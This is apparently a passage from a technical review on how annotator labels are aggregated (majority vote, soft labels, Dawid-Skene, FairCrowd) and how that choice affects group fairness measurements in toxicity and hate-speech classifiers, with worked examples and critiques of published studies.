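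Only one of their four datasets had enough demographic variety for the comparison. It contains 4,554 messages with about 32 ratings each. The researchers took the quarter of annotators closest to each model and calculated what share of each demographic group fell within it. If demographic group made no difference, each share would be about 25%. When they built the models' profiles from the other three datasets, the shares for the ten groups ranged from about 21–22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa to about 28–29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

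These differences are small for groups of this size. There were 169 young men from sub-Saharan Africa, so about 36 were in the closest quarter instead of the expected 42. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in a single group about three times in ten, and the researchers looked at ten groups. The significant difference they report between real and randomised similarity scores is for the scores overall, not for this group.

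The researchers also stress that four models and three datasets gave nearly identical results, and suggest that the models' training data share a bias. But the same annotators appear in every comparison, so the twelve results are not independent. When the researchers built the profiles from the fourth dataset itself, the share for young sub-Saharan men ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model. The models are also small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

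### The hidden cut-off in target-group scores

The most widely used measures for target groups come from Borkan and colleagues, who call them "threshold agnostic". The term refers only to the model's scores, and the measures still depend on a cut-off for the average labels. BPSN AUC, for example, compares toxic posts from outside a group with non-toxic posts from inside it, so it needs a cut-off to decide which posts count as toxic.

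Civil Comments publishes averaged labels, but bias is usually scored against something close to a majority vote, because the averages are usually converted to toxic or non-toxic at a cut-off of 0.5. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) uses this cut-off, "following prior work". At 0.5, 144,334 of the 1,804,874 comments are toxic (8.00%). Borkan and colleagues report the same share, so they almost certainly used the same cut-off.

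An invented example shows how much can depend on this cut-off. A model scores 100 posts about a group. For 80 of them, the average label is 0 and the model's score is 0.2. For the other 20, the average label is 0.4 and the score is 0.6. The model also scores 50 posts that are not about the group, each with an average label of 0.8. It gives half of them a score of 0.5 and half a score of 0.9.

With a cut-off of 0.5, all 100 posts about the group count as non-toxic. The toxic posts that score 0.9 outscore all of them, and those that score 0.5 outscore 80%, so BPSN AUC is 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.3, the 20 disputed posts no longer count as non-toxic and BPSN AUC rises to 1, although the model has not changed.

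BPSN AUC can also fall. Suppose another 50 posts outside the group have an average label of 0.4, and the model scores them 0.1. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 labels them toxic, but they score below every non-toxic post about the group, so BPSN AUC drops to 0.50. The effect depends on which posts are disputed and how the model scores them, so the toxicity rates alone are not enough to predict it.

All five measures that Borkan and colleagues propose share this dependence, and collecting more ratings for each comment does not remove it.

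Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in template sentences, particularly for groups that are often attacked online. The main reason may be that real comments are more varied. Unlike template sentences, they also include comments whose average label is just below 0.5. A model that gives such a comment a high score counts as wrong, even if nearly half of the annotators agreed with it. It is unknown how much of the extra bias comes from these comments.

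Anyone with the published averages could test this by recalculating the scores at several cut-offs. No published study appears to have done so for target groups, or compared scores against averaged labels with scores against majority labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* comes close, reporting BPSN AUC for three models, with lower values for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim" in the control model. But the models were trained on different annotators' ratings, so their predictions also differed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes a gap in fairness evaluation in this area and proposes adapting measures such as statistical parity to fill it.

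### What happens when test labels change at random

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept models fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, rather than switching between averaged and majority labels. They then measured how much each group's calibration error changed. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the comments it gives a 0.8 probability of being toxic really are toxic. Their data included Civil Comments, grouped by the gender that a comment mentions, along with census and credit records.

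Calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the percentage change was 1.5 times as large on average across their experiments with both test and training labels. In the task of predicting income from census data, flipping 10% of the test labels changed calibration error by at least 20%.

Group size may not be the whole reason. If two groups have similar proportions of positive labels and similar predictions, flipping the same percentage of labels should shift both by a similar amount. Small groups give noisier estimates, but they may also have different toxicity rates or different initial calibration errors, and either would affect the percentage change.

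Random flips also simulate a change of rule poorly. If 8% of comments are toxic, flipping 10% of all labels raises the toxic share to 16.4%, mostly by relabelling comments that no annotator found toxic. Lowering a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 relabels only disputed comments, and only from non-toxic to toxic. The effect on bias could be milder than in the experiment if those comments are spread evenly across groups, or much larger if they mostly concern one group.

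## Models trained on majority labels and on soft labels

Training a classifier on different labels can change which posts it flags, whereas re-scoring fixed predictions can change only the measured bias. So far, training on soft labels instead of majority labels has not reliably narrowed the gaps between target groups in toxicity data. The clearest narrowing of a group gap comes from a dataset of legal enquiries. Soft-label training does bring a model's scores closer to the share of annotators who object to a post, which improves results on some fairness measures even when the model flags the same posts.

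### Accuracy on Wikipedia and Twitter

In an early comparison, *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten people judge whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack. They then trained simple classifiers, which counted words or short sequences of characters, on either majority labels or soft labels. The table shows how well each classifier ranked comments by the majority's verdict (AUC) and by the share of annotators who saw an attack (rank correlation), with both measures multiplied by 100.

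| Classifier | AUC, majority labels | AUC, soft labels | Correlation, majority labels | Correlation, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

Soft labels improved both measures for every classifier, so they helped even in predicting the majority label. A likely reason is that a majority label treats a six-to-four vote the same as a unanimous one, although ten other annotators could easily have reversed the closer vote. The researchers did not test whether soft labels changed gaps between demographic groups.

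Wulczyn and colleagues also point out that a model's score means different things under the two kinds of training. A model trained on soft labels predicts the share of annotators who would call a comment an attack, while a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would. If 30% of the annotator pool would call a comment an attack, a panel of ten has a 5% chance of producing a majority that does. A perfect model would therefore score the comment 0.30 after soft-label training and 0.05 after majority-label training. With a cut-off of 0.2 for both, only the soft-label model would flag the comment, which would make it look harsher.

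Even with a cut-off of 0.5, models trained on majority labels and on soft labels can flag different posts when they cannot tell some posts apart. Suppose 60% of a set of similar posts received three toxic votes out of five, and the rest received none. A model trained on majority labels would score them all at 0.60 and flag them, while one trained on soft labels would score them all at 0.36 and flag none. If instead 40% of the posts received five toxic votes and the rest received two, the majority-label model would score them at 0.40 and the soft-label model at 0.64, so only the soft-label model would flag them. Soft labels can therefore raise or lower the number of flagged posts about a group, depending on how annotators' votes on those posts are split.

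With more data and a stronger model, the gain in accuracy nearly disappeared. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) trained Google's BERT language model on about 380,000 tweets with 1.9 million labels for "marginally abusive" content. The area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare categories better than AUC does, rose from 0.6811 with majority labels to 0.6832 with soft labels. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the majority-label model's results had a standard deviation of 0.0048, more than twice the gain.

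The test labels came from a majority vote, with ties counted as abusive, so the experiment could not show whether soft labels helped to predict the share of annotators who objected. Training on 80% of the data gave similar results, which suggests that the dataset was large enough to make the extra information in soft labels less useful. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag still recommend soft labels because these labels slightly improved this measure for every aggregation method tested. The researchers left fairness to future work.

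### Target groups in the Social Bias Inference Corpus

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, made the most direct test of whether soft labels narrow group gaps. They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and the much larger OLMo 2, on majority labels and with four methods that keep annotators' disagreement:

- Repeated labelling includes a post once for each annotator, with that person's answer as the label.
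- Soft labelling trains the model to match the distribution of answers, using cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error.
- Jensen–Shannon training uses the same distribution but a different measure of error.
- Soft F1 training directly maximises the overlap between the predicted and actual distributions.

One of their two datasets was the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), where annotators answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers sorted its target groups into seven broad categories, including race, gender and disability. The other dataset, TAG, is private and holds about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems from people seeking free help through Justice Connect, an Australian non-profit. On average, 5.5 lawyers assigned each problem to one or more of 33 legal areas. TAG's six groups are author groups because they describe the people asking for help, such as older people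 and those on low incomes.

The fairness score starts with soft F1, which the researchers calculate separately for each possible answer:

soft F1 = 2 × Σ min(P, Q) / Σ (P + Q)

Here P is the share of annotators who gave the answer, Q is the model's predicted probability of it, and Σ adds up the values for all posts. For each group, the researchers calculate soft F1 for posts that belong to the group and for all other posts, then divide the lower value by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal performance. They combine the groups' ratios, s₁, s₂ and so on, using weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1:

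combined score = (w₁s₁ᶜ + w₂s₂ᶜ + …)^(1/c)

They then combine the scores for the different answers in the same way. The exponent c controls how much the lowest ratios count. For two equally weighted groups with ratios of 0.9 and 0.3, the combined score is 0.60 when c is 1, 0.32 when c is −10 and 0.84 when c is 10. The main results use c = 1, with equal weights for SBIC and weights based on Justice Connect's priorities for TAG.

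In the table, performance is soft F1 across all answers, and both measures are multiplied by 100. A dagger marks a significant difference from majority labels (p < 0.05).

| Model and training method | SBIC performance | SBIC fairness | TAG performance | TAG fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, majority labels | 75.3 | 45.7 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| OLMo 2, repeated labelling | 78.9† | 46.0 | 70.4† | 72.8† |
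| OLMo 2, soft labelling | 78.3† | 46.3 | 69.0† | 72.2† |
| OLMo 2, Jensen–Shannon | 78.6† | 44.2 | 66.3† | 68.9† |
| OLMo 2, soft F1 | 79.6† | 42.6 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 77.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| RoBERTa, repeated labelling | 78.7† | 41.9 | 71.5† | 72.8† |
| RoBERTa, soft labelling | 78.0 | 48.5 | 70.6† | 72.3† |
| RoBERTa, Jensen–Shannon | 78.1 | 43.1 | 70.7† | 71.1† |
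| RoBERTa, soft F1 | 79.1† | 39.2† | 66.9 | 70.4 |

On SBIC, models trained with methods that keep annotators' disagreement do not differ significantly in fairness from models trained on majority labels in seven of eight comparisons, and are significantly less fair in the other. On the legal data, they are fairer in all eight comparisons, and six of these differences are significant.

Each result averages only three training runs, so a real difference could fail to reach significance. The largest gain on SBIC, from 42.9 to 48.5 for RoBERTa with soft labelling, probably comes more from training settings than from the labels. In repeated labelling, a post with three annotators appears three times, and the cross-entropy summed over those copies is exactly three times the cross-entropy for the post's soft label. The two methods therefore minimise nearly the same quantity, yet RoBERTa's fairness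 scores for them differ by 6.6 points, which is more than the difference between any method and majority labels.

The researchers tuned RoBERTa's settings separately for each method, and the learning rate they chose for soft labelling was about 30 times the rate for repeated labelling. OLMo 2 used the same settings throughout and scored almost the same with the two methods (46.0 and 46.3), both within one point of its score for majority labels. On the legal data, however, OLMo 2 gained about ten points with the same settings, so tuning does not explain that improvement.

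The fairness score also mixes differences in a model's accuracy with differences in how often posts about each group are offensive. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, catching 80% of offensive posts and wrongly flagging 10% of the others, whichever group a post mentions. Its F1 score is 0.84 if half the posts mentioning a group are offensive and 0.59 if a tenth are, so two such groups would have a fairness ratio of 0.70. The low scores on SBIC are therefore not direct evidence of unequal error rates, and they don't show whether a model is too harsh or too lenient towards a group.

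### Giving priority to the worst-off group

To see how much the results depended on the choice of weights, Kurniawan and colleagues recalculated fairness with thousands of random weights and exponents between −15 and 15. For most combinations of model and method on SBIC, in more than 70% of these settings majority labels were not significantly fairer. Methods that keep disagreement were significantly fairer in at most about a quarter of the settings. The recalculations all use the same few training runs, so they test how sensitive the results are to the definition of fairness, not whether new runs would give the same results.

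When the exponent was below −5, so that the lowest-scoring groups counted most, any advantage of soft labels disappeared. The researchers describe the two kinds of training as comparable in this range, although they count majority labels as significantly fairer in about half of these settings. The exponent therefore matters to anyone concerned mainly with the group on which a classifier performs worst.

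In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) give each annotator's answer a weight that depends on the post, then adjust the weights during training to reduce the model's error on whichever group has the highest error. They report better average and worst-group accuracy than other methods on HateXplain and on two datasets from a security company. But the groups are not demographic, and the method requires a small set of posts whose correct labels are known, so someone must already have settled any disagreements about those posts.

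### Raising the weight of minority answers

To find out why soft labels helped on the legal data, Kurniawan and colleagues varied the weight given to less popular answers. They made each answer's probability proportional to its number of votes raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. If one answer gets four votes and another gets one, their probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20 when τ is 1, which is the ordinary soft label. They are 0.94 and 0.06 when τ is 0.5, which is close to a majority label, and 0.67 and 0.33 when τ is 2.

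Fairness was low at small values of τ, peaked at τ = 1 and then stayed roughly level. Performance also peaked at τ = 1, as expected, because the test labels always used that value. Fairness may also have risen partly because the training labels became more like the test labels. But fairness did not fall much at higher temperatures, where the training labels became less like the test labels again, so the minority answers probably contain information that helps some groups.

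The researchers suggest that lawyers with rare specialisms notice problems that their colleagues miss, and that these problems are more common in certain groups. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the result may not apply to toxicity, where a dissenting annotator may have a different opinion rather than more expertise. Some legal test groups are also very small. The comparison for LGBTQ+ people, for instance, compares 29 enquiries with eight.

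### How the scoring rule can favour the training rule

Kurniawan and colleagues varied how they trained their models but scored all of them against soft labels. They acknowledge that this scoring could favour soft-label training, but reply that majority-label training beat many soft-label methods under the same scoring in their earlier work. That result shows that soft-label training does not always score higher, but the scoring could still favour it.

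An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Three annotators judge each post. Half the posts about group A receive three toxic votes and half receive none. Half the posts about group B receive two toxic votes and half receive one. One model reproduces the majority labels exactly, and another reproduces the average labels exactly. With a cut-off of 0.5, they flag the same posts, but their fairness ratios differ:

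| | Scored against soft labels | Scored against majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Model trained on soft labels | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Each model appears perfectly fair when tested on the kind of label it was trained on. When tested on the other kind, it appears unfair, with a lower F1 score for the group with more annotator disagreement. A moderator who used either model to remove posts would treat both groups identically.

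Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, used both kinds of score. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. They then trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and on individual labels, with a separate output for each annotator.

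The table averages the results for the two models. In each cell, the first number is macro-F1 against majority labels, where higher is better. The second is twice the average difference between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who called a comment sexist, where lower is better.

| Training labels | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.754 / 0.500 | 0.738 / 0.511 | 0.760 / 0.512 |
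| Soft | 0.756 / 0.488 | 0.730 / 0.492 | 0.767 / 0.480 |
| Individual | 0.758 / 0.486 | 0.743 / 0.448 | 0.763 / 0.476 |

Egyptian comments have the lowest macro-F1 in every row, but with individual labels they also have the smallest difference from the annotators' votes, so the dialect with the worst result depends on the score used. Soft labels widen the macro-F1 gap between Moroccan and Egyptian comments from 0.022 to 0.037, though that change is within the variation between training runs. The comments and annotators also differ between dialects, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of dialect on the models' performance.

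Bazaid and Zubiaga found no clear difference in macro-F1 between majority labels and either alternative in any of 16 comparisons across the test sets. Soft labels generally brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Training on two-to-one votes pulls a model's scores away from 0 and 1, even on unanimous comments, because the model cannot reliably tell which comments people will dispute. Predictions could therefore match the votes less closely for a group whose posts mostly get unanimous votes, and more closely for a group with more disputed posts.

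### Disputed posts and dissenting annotators

Soft labels do not make disputed posts much easier to classify. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports results for BERT trained on HateXplain with majority, soft and individual labels. Annotators disagreed on about half of the test posts, often only over whether to label a post "hate speech" or "offensive".

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Individual labels |
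|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The researchers see the drop in accuracy from 80% to 58% as a failure that training cannot repair, but they measured accuracy against the majority label. When three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority only 67% of the time. An accuracy of 58% is therefore closer to human performance than the comparison with 80% suggests.

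The soft-label model's lower confidence also comes partly from its training targets. When annotators split two to one, the target is 0.67, so a confidence near that is correct for such a post. The lower confidence could still be useful, because a platform could send low-confidence posts to human moderators.

HateXplain records target groups, but this study does not report separate results for them. Disagreement could produce an accuracy gap between groups. At the study's accuracies of 80% on undisputed posts and 58% on disputed ones, overall accuracy would be 73% for a group if 30% of the posts about it were disputed, and 65% if 70% were. Soft labels would leave that gap almost unchanged. The gap could be smaller if the task were only to separate toxic from non-toxic posts.

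Models that predict each annotator's answer keep the most information about disagreement, but they need enough ratings from each person. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) compared such models with one trained on majority labels, using 9,814 tweets that each had five ratings of offensiveness. The majority-label model predicted individual annotators' answers with an F1 score of 66.8. A model with a separate output for each annotator scored only 61.9, because many annotators had rated too few tweets to train their own output. The researchers' own model scored 69.7. It uses one output for all annotators and represents each annotator as a set of numbers that it adds to its representation of the text.

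Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets, including SBIC and Measuring Hate Speech. Even these algorithms tended to make larger errors for annotators who disagreed more often with others about the same texts. They did not make significantly larger errors for annotators who had supplied fewer ratings.

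This pattern could arise because the algorithms miss minority opinions or because some dissenters answer carelessly, which would make their ratings hard to predict whatever their opinions. The study did not test whether training on majority labels would widen the gap, but it does show that keeping individual ratings is not enough to make a model equally accurate for everyone who supplied them.

### Training on the minority's answer

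A more drastic way to include dissenters is to use their answer as the label. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* compares majority labels with "minority labels", the answers that the fewest annotators gave, in two datasets about sexism. In one of them, which has 5,700 posts with five annotators each, 31.5% of test posts were labelled sexist under majority labels and 34.3% under minority labels.

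The difference was much larger in the predictions of models trained on these labels. BERT classified 31.5% of posts as sexist after training on majority labels and 43.4% after training on minority labels, a difference of 11.9 points. (The paper gives 9.9, which does not match its percentages.) For RoBERTa, the shares were 28.3% and 48.6%, a difference of 20.3 points. The researchers interpret this as models amplifying a bias in the data.

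But the share of posts labeled sexist differs by only about 3 points because most of the changes cancel out. The annotators were unanimous on 66% of posts, and on the other 34% the minority yes/no label is the opposite of the majority label. About 18% of posts changed from non-sexist to sexist, and about 16% changed the other way. A model trained on minority labels has to learn that posts all annotators found sexist are sexist, but that posts most but not all of them found sexist are not. Its predictions could easily become less accurate in one direction without amplifying any bias against a group.

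The other dataset gives better evidence that training can make a small category almost disappear from a model's predictions. It has 11 types of sexism, three annotators per post and an expert's label. "Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice" accounted for 3.3% of the majority labels in the test data, but RoBERTa chose it for only 0.15% of posts after training on majority labels. The share fell from 2.2% to 0.5% with expert labels and from 4.1% to 2.5% with minority labels. Rare categories are hard to learn under any labelling rule, and majority voting can make them rarer.

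In a sample of 100 disputed posts from the yes/no dataset, the researchers judged that 69% of the disagreements reflected a defensible reading and the rest were noise. Soft labels limit the effect of careless answers by counting each only as its share of the vote, whereas one careless annotator out of five can decide a minority label.

### Ratings and categories in Korean news comments

The format of the labels can also affect group gaps, even when annotators' answers are combined in the same way. In *K-HATERS*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected 192,158 Korean news comments with ratings from 0 to 2 for offensiveness towards several kinds of target, including gender, age and religion. They trained some models to predict the raw ratings and others to predict four categories derived from them: normal, offensive and two levels of hate. To score the models, they converted the predicted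 ratings into the same four categories.

The researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest error rates across kinds of target. They tested two versions of each model, one also trained on the words annotators had highlighted.

| | False positive rate gap, categories | False positive rate gap, ratings | True positive rate gap, categories | True positive rate gap, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
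| Without highlighted words | 0.310 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.316 |
| With highlighted words | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.247 | 0.330 |

Training on categories narrowed the false positive rate gap in one version and widened it in the other, but both differences are less than 1.5 times their standard error, so neither is reliable. Training on categories clearly narrowed the true positive rate gap in both versions, by 0.07 and 0.08, so the models detected the various kinds of hate more evenly.

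Each comment appears to have had only one annotator, so this is not a comparison of averaging and voting. The models trained on categories also had an advantage, because they learned the same categories the researchers used for scoring. A model trained on ratings had to make 13 predictions per comment, and predicting 1 instead of 0 for a single target group was enough to get a normal comment classified as hate.

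## Tests of aggregation algorithms designed to narrow group gaps

Developers can also try to narrow a group gap before training by replacing the average or majority vote with an algorithm that estimates how reliable or biased each annotator is, an approach computer scientists call truth discovery. In the tests so far, giving more weight to accurate annotators has slightly widened the gaps between groups. Algorithms designed to limit the demographic parity gap do narrow it, but it is harder to show that their labels are better.

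### Weighting annotators by their errors

The Dawid-Skene algorithm, published in 1979, assumes that every post has one true label. For yes/no ratings, it estimates two rates for each annotator: how often they call a toxic post toxic, and how often they call a non-toxic post toxic. Because the true labels are unknown, it starts with a guess for each post, such as the majority label, and estimates the rates by comparing each annotator's answers with the guesses. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each post is toxic, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

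One reliable annotator can outvote two unreliable ones. If someone who is right 95% of the time calls a post toxic and two people who are right 60% of the time call it non-toxic, the probability that the post is toxic is 89% (assuming that toxic and non-toxic posts are equally common), but a majority vote would label it non-toxic.

The standard algorithm does not account for target groups, and it measures annotators' reliability by how often they agree with the consensus. If most annotators misread a dialect, the algorithm will rate the few who understand it as less reliable and give their labels less weight.

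Dawid-Skene also hides disagreement. *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) gives the example of ten annotators who are each right 90% of the time and split six to four. The average label is 0.6, but Dawid-Skene's estimate is 0.988. The higher figure makes sense if four people made a mistake, but not if 40% of readers hold a different opinion.

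Their alternative, Soft Dawid-Skene, estimates a share of opinion for each post instead of a single true label. For yes/no ratings, an annotator's chance of voting "toxic" is

z × t + (1 − z) × f

where z is the share of opinion that considers the post toxic, t is the annotator's chance of calling a wholly toxic post toxic, and f is their chance of calling a wholly non-toxic post toxic. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the six-to-four vote gives z = 0.625.

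In a simulation with 1,000 annotators and 100 posts, the average error in the estimated shares was 0.016 for Soft Dawid-Skene, 0.021 for plain averaging and 0.414 for Dawid-Skene. The true shares clustered around one half, so rounding each to 0 or 1 would also have produced an error of about 0.41. Soft Dawid-Skene had an advantage because Ueda and colleagues generated the votes using its assumptions.

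The researchers also tested ways to correct for an unbalanced mix of annotators, using judgements about whom a self-driving car should save. They exaggerated the differences between men's and women's answers, then left out half of the women. The most accurate method was a weighted average that gave men and women equal influence. But they scored every method against the plain average of the balanced data, which favours averaging. The test also deals with groups of annotators, so it does not show whether any method narrows a gap between target groups.

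### Correcting each annotator's bias

*Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2020) presents FairTD, an algorithm designed to keep the parity gap in the final labels between the groups that annotators judge within a chosen limit. It treats each answer as the sum of the true label, the annotator's bias towards the group, and random error. If an annotator's answers about one group are 0.2 too high on average, subtracting the bias changes a toxic vote from 1 to 0.8 and a non-toxic vote from 0 to −0.2. FairTD corrects the answers of annotators who break the parity limit in this way, gives more weight to accurate annotators, and repeats the process until the labels meet the limit.

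Li and colleagues compared FairTD with two other methods, one that removes bias from the answers before combining them and one that changes the finished labels (Post-TD). FairTD was the most accurate of the three. In some settings it was also more accurate than truth discovery without a fairness limit, because it removed some low-quality answers as well.

Singer and colleagues object that FairTD has no proof of convergence and that it assumes normally distributed errors, even though the answers can only be yes or no.

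### FairCrowd: a separate cut-off for each group

Their own algorithm, FairCrowd, leaves the annotators' answers alone. Instead of the majority vote's single cut-off of one half, it uses a separate cut-off for each group:

cut-off for group A = ½ + β / (2 × A's share of posts)

cut-off for group B = ½ − β / (2 × B's share of posts)

The algorithm chooses β in four steps:

1. It takes a score between 0 and 1 for each post from any aggregation rule. For majority voting, the score is the average label.
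2. It spreads out scores of 0.96 or more, because Dawid-Skene often pushes scores so close to 1 that the next step fails.
3. It finds the β that keeps the parity gap within the limit with the fewest expected labelling errors. If the gap is already within the limit, β is 0 and nothing changes.
4. It labels posts above their group's cut-off toxic and posts below it non-toxic. Posts exactly at the cut-off get a random label, with the odds set so that the gap meets the limit.

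(The published formula for the second step would spread the top scores across the whole range from 0 to 1, putting some of the posts most likely to be toxic below the cut-off. This is probably a misprint.)

As an example, take 100 posts about each of two groups, with five annotators per post and a parity limit of 0.05.

| Toxic votes | Posts about A | Posts about B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 20 | 20 |
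| 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 or 1 | 60 | 60 |

A majority vote labels 40 posts about A and 20 about B toxic, a gap of 0.20. FairCrowd raises β to 0.1, which moves the cut-off to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The 20 posts about A with three toxic votes are now exactly at the cut-off, and each has a 25% chance of a toxic label. On average, FairCrowd labels 25 posts about A and 20 about B toxic, so the gap is 0.05.

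If the posts in the first and last rows have the same averages in both groups, the average labels differ by only 0.04 between the groups. In that case, most of the original gap came from converting the averages to binary labels at a cutoff of one half, and FairCrowd largely removes that part of the gap. However, it can give different labels to posts with identical votes. A post with three toxic votes is always labeled toxic if it mentions B, but usually non-toxic if it mentions A.

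The cut-off moves further for smaller groups, because changing the toxic share of a small group takes fewer relabelled posts. If A accounted for 10% of posts, its cut-off would move nine times as far as B's.

The proof that FairCrowd makes the fewest possible errors within the parity limit assumes that each score is the true probability that a post is toxic. If annotators are 90% accurate, for example, an average label of 0.6 is not that probability. FairCrowd can meet the parity limit even with poor scores.

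### Accurate annotators with large gaps

In *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) tested whether ordinary truth discovery handles biased annotators. They hypothesized that biased annotators are common, that they can change majority labels, that they worsen truth discovery's performance, that the resulting labels harm classifiers, and that fair training methods cannot fully undo this harm.

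The researchers used two datasets. In Crowd Judgement, groups of 20 people each judged the same 50 defendants from the COMPAS data, predicting whether they would reoffend within two years. The other was a sample of 14,000 comments from Jigsaw's dataset.

More accurate annotators were not necessarily fairer. Jigsaw annotators who were right 80% to 90% of the time had an average parity gap of 0.45, larger than that of less accurate annotators. Removing annotators with large gaps made the labels less accurate and left some posts with no annotators.

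However, these individual gaps are weak evidence of bias. An annotator who matches the true labels will have whatever gap those labels have. Small samples also produce gaps by chance. Someone who calls 10% of comments toxic regardless of group, and who judges ten comments about each of two groups, will have a gap of 0.10 on average if the measure ignores direction. In Crowd Judgement, the average individual gap was between 0.36 and 0.62, depending on accuracy, but the gap in the majority labels was only 0.17, so many of the individual gaps must have cancelled out.

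The next table compares majority voting with Dawid-Skene and with Learning from Crowds, a closely related algorithm that also estimates each annotator's error rates. The error rate gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

| Dataset and rule | Accuracy | Parity gap | Error rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd Judgement, majority vote | 0.658 | 0.166 | 0.120 |
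| Crowd Judgement, Dawid-Skene | 0.663 | 0.183 | 0.136 |
| Crowd Judgement, Learning from Crowds | 0.664 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| Jigsaw, majority vote | 0.92 | 0.607 | 0.016 |
| Jigsaw, Dawid-Skene | 0.93 | 0.636 | 0.051 |
| Jigsaw, Learning from Crowds | 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.060 |

The two weighted methods were slightly more accurate than majority voting and had slightly larger gaps on both datasets. In Crowd Judgement, the gain in accuracy was about six defendants out of 1,000.

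The parity gap of 0.61 in the Jigsaw majority labels is surprisingly large. The error rates were nearly equal, so most of the gap must have been in the ground truth, where the share of toxic comments must have differed by at least 0.59 between the two groups. In the full dataset, even comments that mention homosexuality are labelled toxic only 28% of the time. Lazier and colleagues do not explain how they chose or grouped their comments, so this gap is weak evidence about Jigsaw's data in general.

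They then trained classifiers on the combined labels and on the ground truth. Training on the combined labels reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points and changed the parity gap by 0.04 to 0.07. The researchers conclude that the classifiers trained on combined labels were less fair. But they describe the reported figures as the ground-truth classifier's result minus the other classifier's, and the figures are positive, which would mean the classifiers trained on combined labels had smaller parity gaps. Either the researchers subtracted in the other order for fairness or their conclusion is wrong.

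For the final hypothesis, they compared FairTD with two training methods that limit a classifier's bias, applied to labels from majority voting and Dawid-Skene. FairTD often matched or outperformed the better of the two. The comparison supports the conclusion that fair training did not reliably make up for biased labels and that correcting the labels first is a reasonable alternative. Singer and colleagues cite the study for a stronger claim, that fair training after ordinary aggregation is not enough.

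### FairCrowd's results

Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on simulated data, Crowd Judgement, 5,000 Jigsaw comments and 50,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech. They combined FairCrowd with majority voting, Dawid-Skene and a version of Bayesian aggregation that estimates annotators' error rates from posts with known labels. They measured F1 against the ground truth for each parity limit.

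FairCrowd had higher F1 scores than Post-TD, especially under strict limits. Post-TD uses only the finished labels, not how the annotators split. On Measuring Hate Speech, where hateful comments are rare, results varied more between test samples and FairCrowd was only competitive.

Majority voting with FairCrowd did at least as well as FairTD on the simulated data and Crowd Judgement. The researchers infer that FairTD's more elaborate way of combining answers adds nothing. They could not compare the two on the other datasets because FairTD had not finished after 30 hours. FairCrowd took less than two seconds.

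A stricter parity limit usually lowered F1, but not always. On Crowd Judgement, majority voting with FairCrowd scored about the same at every limit.

Bayesian aggregation performed best on the simulated data and Crowd Judgement, but majority voting beat it on Jigsaw. According to the researchers, this is because Jigsaw's annotators are very reliable and many rated too few comments for anyone to estimate their error rates well.

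### Where the ground truth comes from

The Jigsaw result may also reflect how the benchmark was made. Borkan and colleagues describe only annotators as a source of toxicity labels for these comments, so the "ground truth" is almost certainly an aggregate of the annotators' ratings, probably with a cutoff of one half. If so, an algorithm that sides with more accurate annotators against the majority will usually be marked wrong, even when it is right.

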